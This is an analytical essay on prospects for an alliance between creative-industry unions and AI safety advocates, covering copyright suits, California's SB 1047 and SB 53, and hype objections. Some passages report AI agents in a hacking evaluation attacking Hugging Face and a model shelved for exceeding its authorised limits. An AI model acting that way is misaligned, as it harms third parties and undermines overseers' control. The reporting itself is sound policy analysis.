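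An alliance would force safety advocates to decide what to say about Anthropic. If they joined authors in condemning it, they might lose a supporter whose endorsement helps rebut the claim that safety rules are unworkable. If they said nothing, authors could reasonably suspect them of protecting a friend. The problem continues because the settlement covers only past piracy, as Mondaq's *What You Need To Know About The Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* explains, and some authors refused it. In June 2026, more than 100 of them sued Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and another co-founder, alleging that they infringed nearly 500 works, according to the plaintiffs' press release, EIN Presswire's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic replies that a three-year time limit bars the claims, as Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports.

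Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while it was settling the authors' case, which is some evidence against the fear that copyright suits drive developers away from safety rules. But the settlement may have been too small to change its politics, and a developer facing ruin might behave differently. According to an article on the case at Tech Policy Press, Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion in the week the parties first proposed the deal, which makes the payment less than 1% of the company's value.

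Authors can also ask why a developer would want regulation. When Yandle applied his model to AI, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, he cast developers as the potential bootleggers. He had in mind OpenAI's Sam Altman, who asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license AI systems, and he suspected that established companies would help write standards that kept out newcomers. Rights holders don't appear in his account. On that reading, safety advocates already have commercial partners in the developers, who have their own interests, and an alliance with rights holders would add a second group that is suing those developers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that such alliances need not be cynical, because people in an industry may share the advocates' concerns.

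### Overlap on particular measures

Supporters of the alliance reply that partners need to agree only on a particular measure, and can disagree on the next one. At a march past AI companies' London offices, Maxime Fournes of the campaign group PauseAI Global told the crowd that they had come with different concerns, including art, but had all concluded that AI should slow down, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. The website If Anyone Builds It cites the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union saw each other as threats but set up a hotline and cooperated on nonproliferation treaties because neither wanted a nuclear war.

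Critics accept part of this reply. Barnett did not object to safety advocates who said they favoured delay for their own reasons. Leicht recommends small organisations that each speak for one constituency, such as artists on copyright, because such a group can help in a particular fight without tying its reputation to anyone else's. But this defence of cooperation gives up the claim that it will last. It would justify asking a record label to support a disclosure bill this year, but not relying on the label to support a testing bill after it has signed its licences.

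*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) gives unions, at least, a reason to stay involved. It argues that the protections American writers and actors won in their contracts are temporary unless governments write them into law, and that the outcome depends on how united the opponents of AI replacement are. A union that agreed would keep lobbying after its strike ended. But the danger the paper describes here is people becoming economically useless, and a law to prevent that might not mention tests for dangerous capabilities.

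### The factual questions in dispute

Supporters and critics of the alliance disagree about the answers to these questions:

- Do creators' organisations spend money, time or political favours on safety bills that bring them no direct gain?
- Do people and organisations that sign joint statements go on to do anything for the cause they signed for?
- Can one disclosure law give rights holders the records they need and also tell safety regulators what they need to know?
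- Do rights holders stop pressing for regulation once developers have paid them?
- Would US rights holders accept federal preemption, a national law that overrides state AI laws, in return for likeness and licensing rights, an exchange that the White House framework of March 2026 raises?
- Do copyright claims slow the most dangerous AI development, or do they mostly burden small companies and safety researchers?
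- Does a bill that combines copyright with safety win more votes, or does each issue hold up the other, as the delayed UK AI bill might suggest?

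## Creators who regard catastrophic risk as industry hype

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Many of the creators whom AI safety advocates would like to recruit suspect that such warnings are exactly that. Their usual word is "hype", which can stand for at least four different claims:

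- Catastrophic risk is false, because AI systems can't do what the warnings describe and won't be able to soon.
- Talk of catastrophe advertises the product, since a machine that could end the world must be worth buying.
- It diverts attention from theft, job loss and deepfakes.
- It invites rules that the largest companies write to suit themselves.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. A firm that removes asbestos profits from people's fear of it, but asbestos is still dangerous. Whether a creator who talks about hype could work with safety advocates depends on which claim the creator means.

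### What the unions said in September and October 2026

Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports Coxon's September warning that OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had spent three years, were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

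The Verge then asked Disney, Netflix, Amazon, Lionsgate and other studios for their reaction, along with film startups that promote generative AI. None replied, but SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East did. Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026) reproduces part of the resulting article, which reports that entertainment labour groups were urging the public to "stay focused on what's already happening". This is the reporter's summary, not a union's own statement, so it is weak evidence of the unions' views. In that summary, the groups object to where attention is going, but they don't accuse Coxon of selling anything or call the danger imaginary. Those claims would be awkward for SAG-AFTRA, which signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a joint statement on AI policy, and supported SB 1047.

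The Verge itself said that film production tools seem less dangerous than the systems that alarmed Coxon, though they do threaten some jobs. It also compared the researchers who spoke out after his resignation with the Hollywood unions of 2023. In both cases, workers demanded limits on what their employers did with AI. Unions may find this similarity a more natural reason for sympathy than any estimate of extinction risk.

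The next month, the Writers Guild announced a partnership with Cloak, whose software makes a document unreadable to most AI models but leaves it looking normal to people. TheWrap reports that members get the software free, and that other writers can add it for $10 when they register a script with the Guild. Tens of thousands of writers use the registration service before sending work to agents and producers. The Guild's president, Tom Fontana, said the deal would help "fight back against AI companies exploiting writers and other creative workers". He was worried that developers would train on a script after its author had sent it out, and that a producer would read an AI summary instead of the script. Cloak's founder, Rishi Ambavanekar, said he wanted to give writers back some agency.

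*Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company* (Phillips, 2026) describes the software more cautiously, saying it "aims to" scramble documents. Even if it works perfectly, it can't protect a script that a developer has already copied. The Guild is also lobbying for new laws, including New York's FAIR News Act, which would require a disclaimer on news written wholly or substantially by AI. The state legislature had passed the Act and Governor Kathy Hochul was considering it when the Guild announced the deal. Neither the software nor the Act would make a dangerous model safer, and the Guild didn't suggest otherwise. The Guild's work on scripts doesn't mean it has decided that Coxon is wrong.

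### Understanding, surprise and danger

The fullest statement of the hype objection is *The AI Con* (2025) by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute. They argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for a collection of different technologies, and that language models generate text without understanding it. They say that people who fear an all-powerful machine and people who promise one are alike, because both assume the machine is coming.

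Bender had made the technical part of this argument earlier, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written with Timnit Gebru and others. The paper describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to how often they occur together, with no reference to meaning. Links' *It's time to confront big tech's AI offensive* uses the paper to argue that such systems are a dead end and can't lead to the sentient robots that technology leaders promise. The article also cites commentator Ed Zitron's estimate that five companies would spend over $560 billion on AI in two years to earn about $35 billion, though an unprofitable technology can still be dangerous. In August 2026, The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* that OpenAI alone was earning more than $35 billion at a yearly rate.

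Among creators, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang has made this argument most carefully. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he argued that executives who imagine a superintelligence destroying the world in pursuit of a single goal are really describing companies like their own. In *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (2023), he wrote that he was not very convinced that AI would develop its own goals and resist being switched off. He thought it dangerous because it gives owners more power over workers. Chiang plausibly explains why the fear of superintelligence appeals to technology executives, but they could still be right even if their reasons are suspect. A company that behaves as he describes is also a poor candidate to build very powerful AI without supervision.

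Union leaders tend to doubt AI's creative talent. At a 2025 panel recorded by SAG-AFTRA, Sam Wheeler, the executive director of the Writers Guild of America East, asked whether an AI that had never had its heart broken would ever surprise anyone. The Journal's *Irish writers allegedly told they could be replaced by ChatGPT* reports on evidence that Jennifer Davidson, who chairs the Writers' Guild of Ireland, prepared for an Irish parliamentary committee. She concedes that people who say AI will never write prestige television are "probably right", but says a broadcaster would be tempted to replace a team of 30 soap writers if it thought it could do so and come in under budget.

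Davidson's point also works against the claim that catastrophic risk isn't real. AI can put 30 people out of work without writing well, as long as the result is passable. Similarly, software can break into a computer network without understanding language in Bender's sense. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The attack killed nobody and doesn't prove that AI will one day escape control for good. But it makes it hard to argue that such systems are too stupid to cause serious trouble that nobody asked for.

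The sceptics have a stronger case about the numbers. Hubinger's "above 10%" is a personal judgement, not an experimental result. He also said that the risk from present models is low and that he fears superintelligence arising when AI systems improve themselves. Present models' mistakes therefore don't refute his estimate, but present models can't confirm it either.

Creators have another reason to hear the warnings as fiction, because their own industry made films about AI catastrophe. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), Coxon says that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*, a comparison that could easily make his warning sound like fiction to a screenwriter. James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, thinks the danger is real. PC Gamer reports his view that AI won't take over Hollywood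 but might wipe out humanity, most likely through an arms race in which computers fight too fast for people to de-escalate. Cameron nonetheless joined the board of Stability AI in 2024, while illustrators were suing it over its image generator. Believing in catastrophic risk doesn't necessarily lead a filmmaker to oppose AI companies or side with other creators.

### Warnings as advertising

In a 2023 Los Angeles Times column, *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be*, the journalist Brian Merchant argued that companies' warnings about AI serve as advertising. A company that says its product might upend civilisation also implies that the product is enormously powerful. Business customers then buy it because they worry about falling behind their competitors, and the company gains a reputation for candour.

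The best example is from 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse. The decision brought far more press coverage than an ordinary research release would have. OpenAI published the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Frequent warnings also wear out their audience. TheWrap's *The AI Jobs Apocalypse Isn't Here Yet, But the Panic Is Real* cites Mashable's complaint in February 2026 that the industry has a "Chicken Little" problem. Mashable was responding to an essay by the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who said that something much bigger than Covid was coming. The essay had 77 million views, though the scientist Gary Marcus objected that it contained no hard data. TheWrap noted that the jobs Shumer expected to disappear didn't include filmmakers, actors or screenwriters. Shumer sells AI products,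 so it is reasonable to suspect him of advertising.

The charge of hype fits Coxon less well. He had left the company, and NDTV reported in September 2026 that he did so before his equity vested. He also said that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. If warnings were mainly a sales technique, one would expect them to express more fear in public.

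Developers' conduct in 2026 is better evidence than their statements, because some of it cost them money. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, giving up whatever the model would have earned that autumn. The reported reason was that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Few companies would want to buy an assistant with that defect, which counts against the cynical explanation that OpenAI, as with GPT-2, was presenting a model as too powerful to sell to make the next one more desirable.

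A two-week pause is still a small loss for a company of OpenAI's size, and it produced headlines. The 2026 decisions are therefore decent evidence that developers' concern is partly genuine, but they don't show that developers would accept a large and lasting loss. Whether the concern is genuine also doesn't settle how dangerous the models are, since a company can exaggerate a real danger for profit.

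### Attention and the legislative agenda

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. The *Stochastic Parrots* statement issued in response said the letter focused on imaginary future dangers and ignored harms already under way, beginning with the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft". The statement still supported regulating AI companies, and called for a law requiring developers to disclose their training data.

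Roger Cheng (2026), in *'Will AI Kill Us All?' Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, reached a related conclusion for Hollywood readers two days after Coxon resigned. Safety advocates could agree with most of his argument. He called raising the existential threat laudable but thought it missed the need for oversight. He complained that people discuss safeguards for finance, healthcare and Hollywood far more than oversight of the companies that build the models.

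*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025, reports three online survey experiments on whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi preregistered the experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. The 10,800 participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. Participants then answered questions about how much various dangers worried them.

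Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs, which suggests that attention is not a fixed quantity. Every group worried much more about the immediate harms, which is roughly the ranking the unions were asking for in September 2026.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that frightening people about extinction makes them forget about deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about politics. The participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, whereas the September warnings held the public's attention for weeks. The participants also weren't legislators. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a committee can hold only so many hearings and a minister can invite only so many people to a meeting.

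The unions have a stronger complaint about summits, because seats there are limited in a way that public concern isn't. Before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which concentrated on the most advanced models, the Trades Union Congress and more than 100 other organisations and individuals wrote to the prime minister to say that the event had marginalised the workers and communities that AI affects most.

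California offers an example on the other side. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and two bills that protected performers against unauthorised digital replicas. Governor Newsom signed the replica bills and vetoed SB 1047 twelve days later. SB 1047 didn't stop performers from getting their laws, and safety advocates had more reason to feel neglected than performers did, though one state's session can't establish a general rule.

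### Who writes the rules

The best-documented hype claim is that AI companies seek regulation that serves their own interests. A month after Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an AI licensing agency in 2023, TIME published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. It cited documents in which OpenAI argued to European officials that its general-purpose systems shouldn't automatically count as high-risk, a category that carries heavy legal duties. A company can therefore call for regulation in general while resisting the specific rules under discussion.

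Coxon's proposals could reinforce the suspicion. He wrote that pacing agreements between American developers had become more viable, and the Labor Heritage Foundation's excerpt reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had called for the whole industry to slow down. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would also preserve their lead. A slowdown poses a further problem for creators because it would restrict future models but leave current ones, already trained on their work, on sale.

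But the largest companies have mostly opposed binding safety laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to SB 1047. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state regulation of AI. This opposition is evidence against the view that companies promote fear of catastrophe to get favourable laws. The evidence supports a narrower worry, that companies will try to write whatever law seems likely to pass. Creators and safety advocates share an interest in preventing that, and they would need to take part in the drafting to do so.

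### The complaint that creators' losses don't count

Creators have their own grievance about how safety advocates rank harms. In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, told CNN that the concerns of Gebru and other critics weren't as "existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objected that present harms are already existential for the people who suffer them.

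Hinton's ranking rests on simple arithmetic. With eight billion people alive, a policy that lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, not counting future generations. Lost commissions, however many, do far less harm. Anyone who accepts the estimate will put extinction first, and may see a conversation about illustrators' fees as a waste of time.

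To creators, this looks like contempt. In her evidence in Ireland, Davidson describes a film producer who told writers during a dispute that ChatGPT could replace them as creative consultants. She adds that most Irish writers earn nothing close to a living wage from writing. She expects the first cuts to fall on long-running shows, which she says are among the few sources of a reasonable income. Animation Ireland plans to tell the same committee that commissions of children's programmes have fallen by almost 20% worldwide in a year. The Journal takes this to imply that AI is supplying such programmes more cheaply, though the figure alone doesn't show that.

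Safety advocates could keep ranking catastrophic risk first and still avoid much of the offence this causes creators. The ranking is a reason to put most of their effort into that danger, but not to oppose a law on digital replicas that they could support with a signature and an afternoon's work. The If Anyone Builds It website's advice to take no side on AI art goes further than the ranking requires, and an illustrator who has lost her income will probably hear it as indifference.

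### Utah's HB 286 in two vocabularies

When the Chinese company ByteDance released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, SAG-AFTRA said the tool disregarded "basic principles of consent" and hurt performers' ability to earn a living. The Motion Picture Association's chairman, Charles Rivkin, complained that the service lacked "meaningful safeguards against infringement", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns 'Unacceptable' Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*. Safety advocates also demand safeguards, but they usually mean measures to stop a model from helping with a weapon or acting on its own.

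The two vocabularies can describe one bill, though. A campaigner could honestly put most of the duties in HB 286, the Utah bill that Gordon-Levitt supported, in either way:

| Provision of HB 286 | For AI safety advocates | For creators |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Developers explain in advance how they will control a dangerous model | Companies that didn't ask before taking our work must put their promises in writing |
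| Incident reports to a state office | Regulators hear of near misses before a catastrophe | Companies can't keep quiet about the harm they do |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Researchers can warn the public about loss of control | Workers can speak up and keep their jobs |
| Ban on false statements about risk | Developers can't play down a danger | Developers can't lie to the public about their products |

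A creator who believes catastrophic risk is imaginary would see little use in a safety plan for it, and might fear that the state was endorsing the companies' hype. The other provisions could still appeal to such a creator. A ban on false statements about risk might in principle cover invented dangers as well as hidden ones, which should please anyone who objects to hype. Even the Links article, which calls the technology a dead end, argues that people should be able to review AI decisions and override them when necessary. But such a creator would not support a measure whose only benefit is preventing catastrophe, such as a halt to frontier development, however it was worded. The belief that catastrophic risk is hype is the only one of the four claims that rules out joint work, often on the measures safety advocates want most.

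Creators who think the warnings are advertising object to the speech that introduces the bill, not to any provision in the table. The sponsor can answer that objection by leaving out admiring descriptions of the models and calling witnesses who own no shares in an AI developer.

The claim that talk of catastrophic risk diverts attention is also mostly about wording, and partly about scheduling. *What Happens When AI Goes Rogue Inside Netflix, Disney and Paramount?* (Barmack, 2026) shows how the wording can change. A week after Coxon's resignation, Barmack told Hollywood readers that AI might destroy humanity, but that first "it might release your movie without you". A union worried about diverted attention could back HB 286 on those terms, as long as the bill's hearing didn't replace one on digital replicas.

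Creators who fear that AI companies will write the rules have reason to read draft bills closely. They could accept reporting duties that fall on the largest developers and reject a licensing system that only those developers could afford. They could oppose some bills and still work with AI safety advocates.

Campaigners can also go only so far in rewording the case for a safety bill to suit creators. A campaigner who told novelists that the whistleblower clause would expose pirated books would be promising something a safety bill was never meant to deliver. A union that supported HB 286 to get companies' promises in writing would probably want to know whether the danger is real before it backed a power to delay a model's release.

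## Do performers' unions back safety bills that bring them no direct gain?

SAG-AFTRA has backed limits on releasing AI models once, in September 2024, when it asked California's governor to sign SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it offered actors no payment or control over their likenesses. The union's support is the best evidence so far that creators will back safety measures that bring them no direct gain. But the union doesn't appear as a supporter in official records on the next year's safety bill.

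### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis of a later bill, describes what SB 1047 would have required of developers. Before training, they would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have updated the rules on which models the law covered.

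The state's attorney general could have sued developers. If a model killed people or damaged property, the penalty for a first offence could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing. For repeat offences, it could reach 30%. The bill would also have protected employees who reported violations.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then approved the amended text by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. Most of the AI industry wanted a veto, as did several Democrats in Congress, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

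### The union's letter of 9 September

Variety reported that SAG-AFTRA took no part in the debate while SB 1047 was in the Legislature. On 9 September its Sacramento lobbyist, Shane Gusman, wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) says the letter described the bill's safeguards against disasters such as bioweapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But Gusman based his argument mainly on harm to members, whose likenesses people had already stolen or put into fake pornography. He wrote that policymakers therefore had a duty to protect "our members and the public", and called the bill "a measured first step".

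That argument has a gap, since SB 1047 would not have stopped anyone from making a fake nude image of an actress. The union's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, gave Variety a better reason. He said performers had experienced the dangers of one aspect of AI firsthand, and that this bill covered only the very powerful, expensive systems that could cause a mass disaster. "Why not regulate at that level?" he asked.

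SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that did not directly concern its own industry. Its list of legislation for 2024 included 18 other AI bills, mostly about digital replicas, deepfakes and copyright. Other Hollywood unions and companies did not get involved with SB 1047.

The union also wrote before the two digital replica bills it had campaigned for became law. AB 2602 restricts contracts that let a producer use an actor's replica in place of the actor, and AB 1836 requires an estate's consent before anyone replicates a dead performer. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024) reports that the union called AB 2602 one of its top legislative priorities and that the Senate approved it by 37 votes to 1. On 9 September, both bills still needed Newsom's signature, so the union was asking for a further,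 far more contentious favour from the person who could veto them. That carried some risk, though probably not much, given how easily AB 2602 had passed.

Newsom signed both replica bills on 17 September at the union's Los Angeles headquarters, with its leaders beside him. The studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association, had opposed the bills, arguing that they would threaten innovation and lead to expensive lawsuits, according to KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024).

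### Two letters after the signing

On 19 September, Tim Friedlander, the president of the National Association of Voice Actors, and Evelina Ayrapetyan, a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, sent Newsom a letter. They asked him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill that makes developers disclose information about their training data. They said the two bills together would make AI companies more open and accountable.

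This letter came closer to a mutual commitment than anything else in the campaign, because it asked for both a measure that mattered mostly to creators and one that mattered mostly to safety advocates. But only two people signed it. They wrote about elections, public trust and fundamental rights, and did not mention catastrophe. They also did not say what either would do if Newsom signed one bill and vetoed the other.

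Five days later, a group called Artists for Safe AI published a letter signed by more than 125 people in entertainment. Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill* lists the directors J.J. Abrams and Ava DuVernay, the actors Jane Fonda and Pedro Pascal, and the songwriter Diane Warren among the signers. The signers thanked Newsom for the replica laws, then told him that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but "about protecting everyone". They cited a warning from more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies that the most powerful models could soon make biological weapons easier to obtain.

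The letter's signatories included SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, and 12 members of its national board, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. Their signatures are stronger evidence of lasting support than the union's own letter. By 24 September they had the laws they had campaigned for and could have simply thanked the governor, but they chose to put public pressure on a political ally. "We voted for you," they wrote, and Abrams had also given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

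### The veto

Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that month that decisions on bills like SB 1047 depend on how persuasive "the last person on the call" was. He vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before it acted, but he objected to regulating models by their size and cost. A smaller, specialised model might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give people a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

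Newsom did sign AB 2013, so performers and other artists won all three bills that served their own interests and lost the one that the letter had described as protecting everyone. Even before the veto, a person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that some felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare so that people would think he had dealt with AI.

Two of the signatories, Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, went on to argue in TIME that AI safety was no longer science fiction and needed immediate attention (*Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*). Gordon-Levitt also testified for Utah's HB 286 in 2026, so he has supported safety bills in two states, more than a year apart.

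Backing SB 1047 seems to have done little harm to the union's relations with Newsom. A photograph published by StateScoop shows Crabtree-Ireland with him on 27 October 2024, four weeks after he vetoed the bill, at an event to announce a large expansion of California's tax credit for film and television. The event also shows that the union wants many things besides AI laws from any governor of California, so it might hesitate to quarrel with one over a safety bill.

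### Other explanations for the support

Some supporters may have misunderstood the bill. Crimmins wrote in *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* that SB 1047 would further limit deepfakes, and a reader of the union's letter might have concluded roughly the same. Such a misunderstanding can't explain the celebrities' letter, which says that the bill wasn't about artists. The person in touch with the signatories also said that many of them had read the whole bill and had opinions on particular provisions, though this person was anonymous and on the celebrities' side.

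Distrust of technology companies probably explains more. The comedian Adam Conover endorsed SB 1047 in a video, even though he called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing" in the same video. He thought the billionaires who run the industry were creating real risks and doing too little to prevent them. The film director Adam McKay likewise wanted Newsom to show that he wouldn't "cave to Big Tech". People with this motive should be dependable when a bill's opponents are Google, Meta and OpenAI. They might be less interested in a measure that the companies accept, even if it would prevent more harm.

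Others seemed to share the safety advocates' fear. Jason Winston George, an actor on the union's board, had helped negotiate the end of the 2023 strike. He called performers "the canaries in the coal mine" and compared the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the anguished physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*.

The union may also have expected something in return. The Verge thought that SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, which also wrote to Newsom, saw strategic value in joining the coalition behind the bill. SAG-AFTRA wants Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, so it has reason to seek allies. There is no sign of an explicit bargain, though, and safety advocates had little to offer the union because its own bills had already passed the Legislature.

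Above all, SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 took little effort. Signing a letter takes minutes, and the bill's sponsors offered talking points and draft scripts to anyone promoting it online. The union's officers devoted far more time to its own bills. In its announcement of the two replica laws, SAG-AFTRA credits Fisher with lobbying the governor's office and says that its vice president, Jodi Long, testified in person before the Senate Judiciary Committee. For SB 1047, the union sent a letter after the Legislature had finished and asked its members on social media to help.

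### SB 53 and other state safety bills

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which became law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an 11 September analysis of the final version, calls the bill much narrower than SB 1047. SB 53 requires safety plans and incident reports but gives the state no power to block a release, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Lawmakers had also removed a requirement for independent audits.

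The committee's analysis ends with a list of everyone who had registered support or opposition. No performers' union, writers' guild, artists' association, record label or studio is on it. None appears in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) either, whose lists date from 9 September. Other labour groups do appear, including the California Federation of Labor Unions and the state branch of SEIU, a union that had also backed SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA and the California federation are both affiliated with the AFL-CIO, but the federation's support doesn't show what SAG-AFTRA's position was.

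The joint letter of 2024 is a small test case. The Center for AI and Digital Policy is on both lists of SB 53's supporters, and StateScoop reports that it also joined a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. The voice actors' association, which had got its training-data law the year before, is on neither list.

During the same session, SAG-AFTRA backed AB 412, a bill to make developers disclose their use of copyrighted material, according to KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento*. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'* reported that in October 2025 the union praised Newsom for signing SB 683, which protects performers' likenesses. By then the union's president was the actor Sean Astin, who had sent Newsom a detailed personal letter supporting SB 1047.

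In the table below, "not listed" means that an organisation is on neither of the official lists for SB 53. The last column covers New York's RAISE Act and two other state bills. The RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An organisation marked "not checked" in that column may have taken a side.

| Organisation | Bills about its own interests | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, California SB 813 |
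|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | Backed AB 2602, AB 1836 and AB 412; praised SB 683 | Backed it in a letter to the governor | Not listed | Not checked |
| National Association of Voice Actors | President backed AB 2013 | President backed it in a joint letter | Not listed | Not checked |
| Concept Art Association (film and game artists) | Backed AB 2013 | No position found | Not listed | Not checked |
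| Other Hollywood unions | Backed a bill in Congress similar to AB 2013 | Stayed out | Not listed | Not checked |
| Motion Picture Association | Opposed AB 2602 and AB 1836 | No position found | Not listed | Not checked |

The SB 53 column does not prove that performers had lost interest. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA spoke up only after SB 1047 had reached the governor, and the lists for SB 53 stop just before that stage, so a later letter would not appear on them. Famous signatures could also do much less for SB 53 than for SB 1047, so the union may have thought its help unnecessary. SB 53 followed the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047, Anthropic supported it, and the Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0.

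SEIU still registered its support. SAG-AFTRA's known support for state laws on frontier AI is limited to one bill, over a few weeks in 2024 when the fight over that bill was national news.

### What would count as lasting support

SAG-AFTRA would give better evidence of its support for safety bills if it endorsed one at the start of a session and sent an officer to testify for it, as Long did for AB 1836. Another letter to a governor in the last weeks of a famous campaign would add little to the record of 2024. Committee records would show any early endorsement and testimony, and whether the union still supported the bill after amendments had made it less interesting.

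SB 53 will provide opportunities to test whether performers' unions back safety measures that bring them no direct gain. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. A proposal to widen those definitions, or to restore the independent audits, would bring actors no benefit and little publicity. If the unions supported it, especially in a year when they had no replica bill of their own before the Legislature, it would be hard to attribute their support to publicity or trading favours. Opposition to federal preemption would be weaker evidence, because a union that wants to keep California's replica laws has its own reasons to defend state legislation.

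The most convincing evidence would be a union backing a safety bill when doing so could hurt its members. Suppose a governor who opposed the bill let unions know that the film tax credit was also under review. A union that kept backing the bill would be risking its members' jobs for a measure that protects them no more than anyone else.

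## How much do the joint declarations and creator campaigns commit anyone to?

Between October 2025 and October 2026, actors, musicians and YouTubers signed public statements about AI, several of which AI safety organisations wrote or sponsored. None obliges a signatory to lobby for a bill, spend money or turn down a deal. Each also omits either limits on the most dangerous AI, which safety advocates want most, or consent and payment for creative work, which the creative industries want most. A supplement that an American labour body attached to a declaration in March 2026 comes closest to being an exception. A signature can still be informative, because some people risk more than others by signing and some later act on what they signed.

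### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to prevent extreme risks from powerful technology, released its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) explains that they want to stop work towards one technological goal, not every use of AI. So a film editor who uses AI tools every day could sign without changing how she works.

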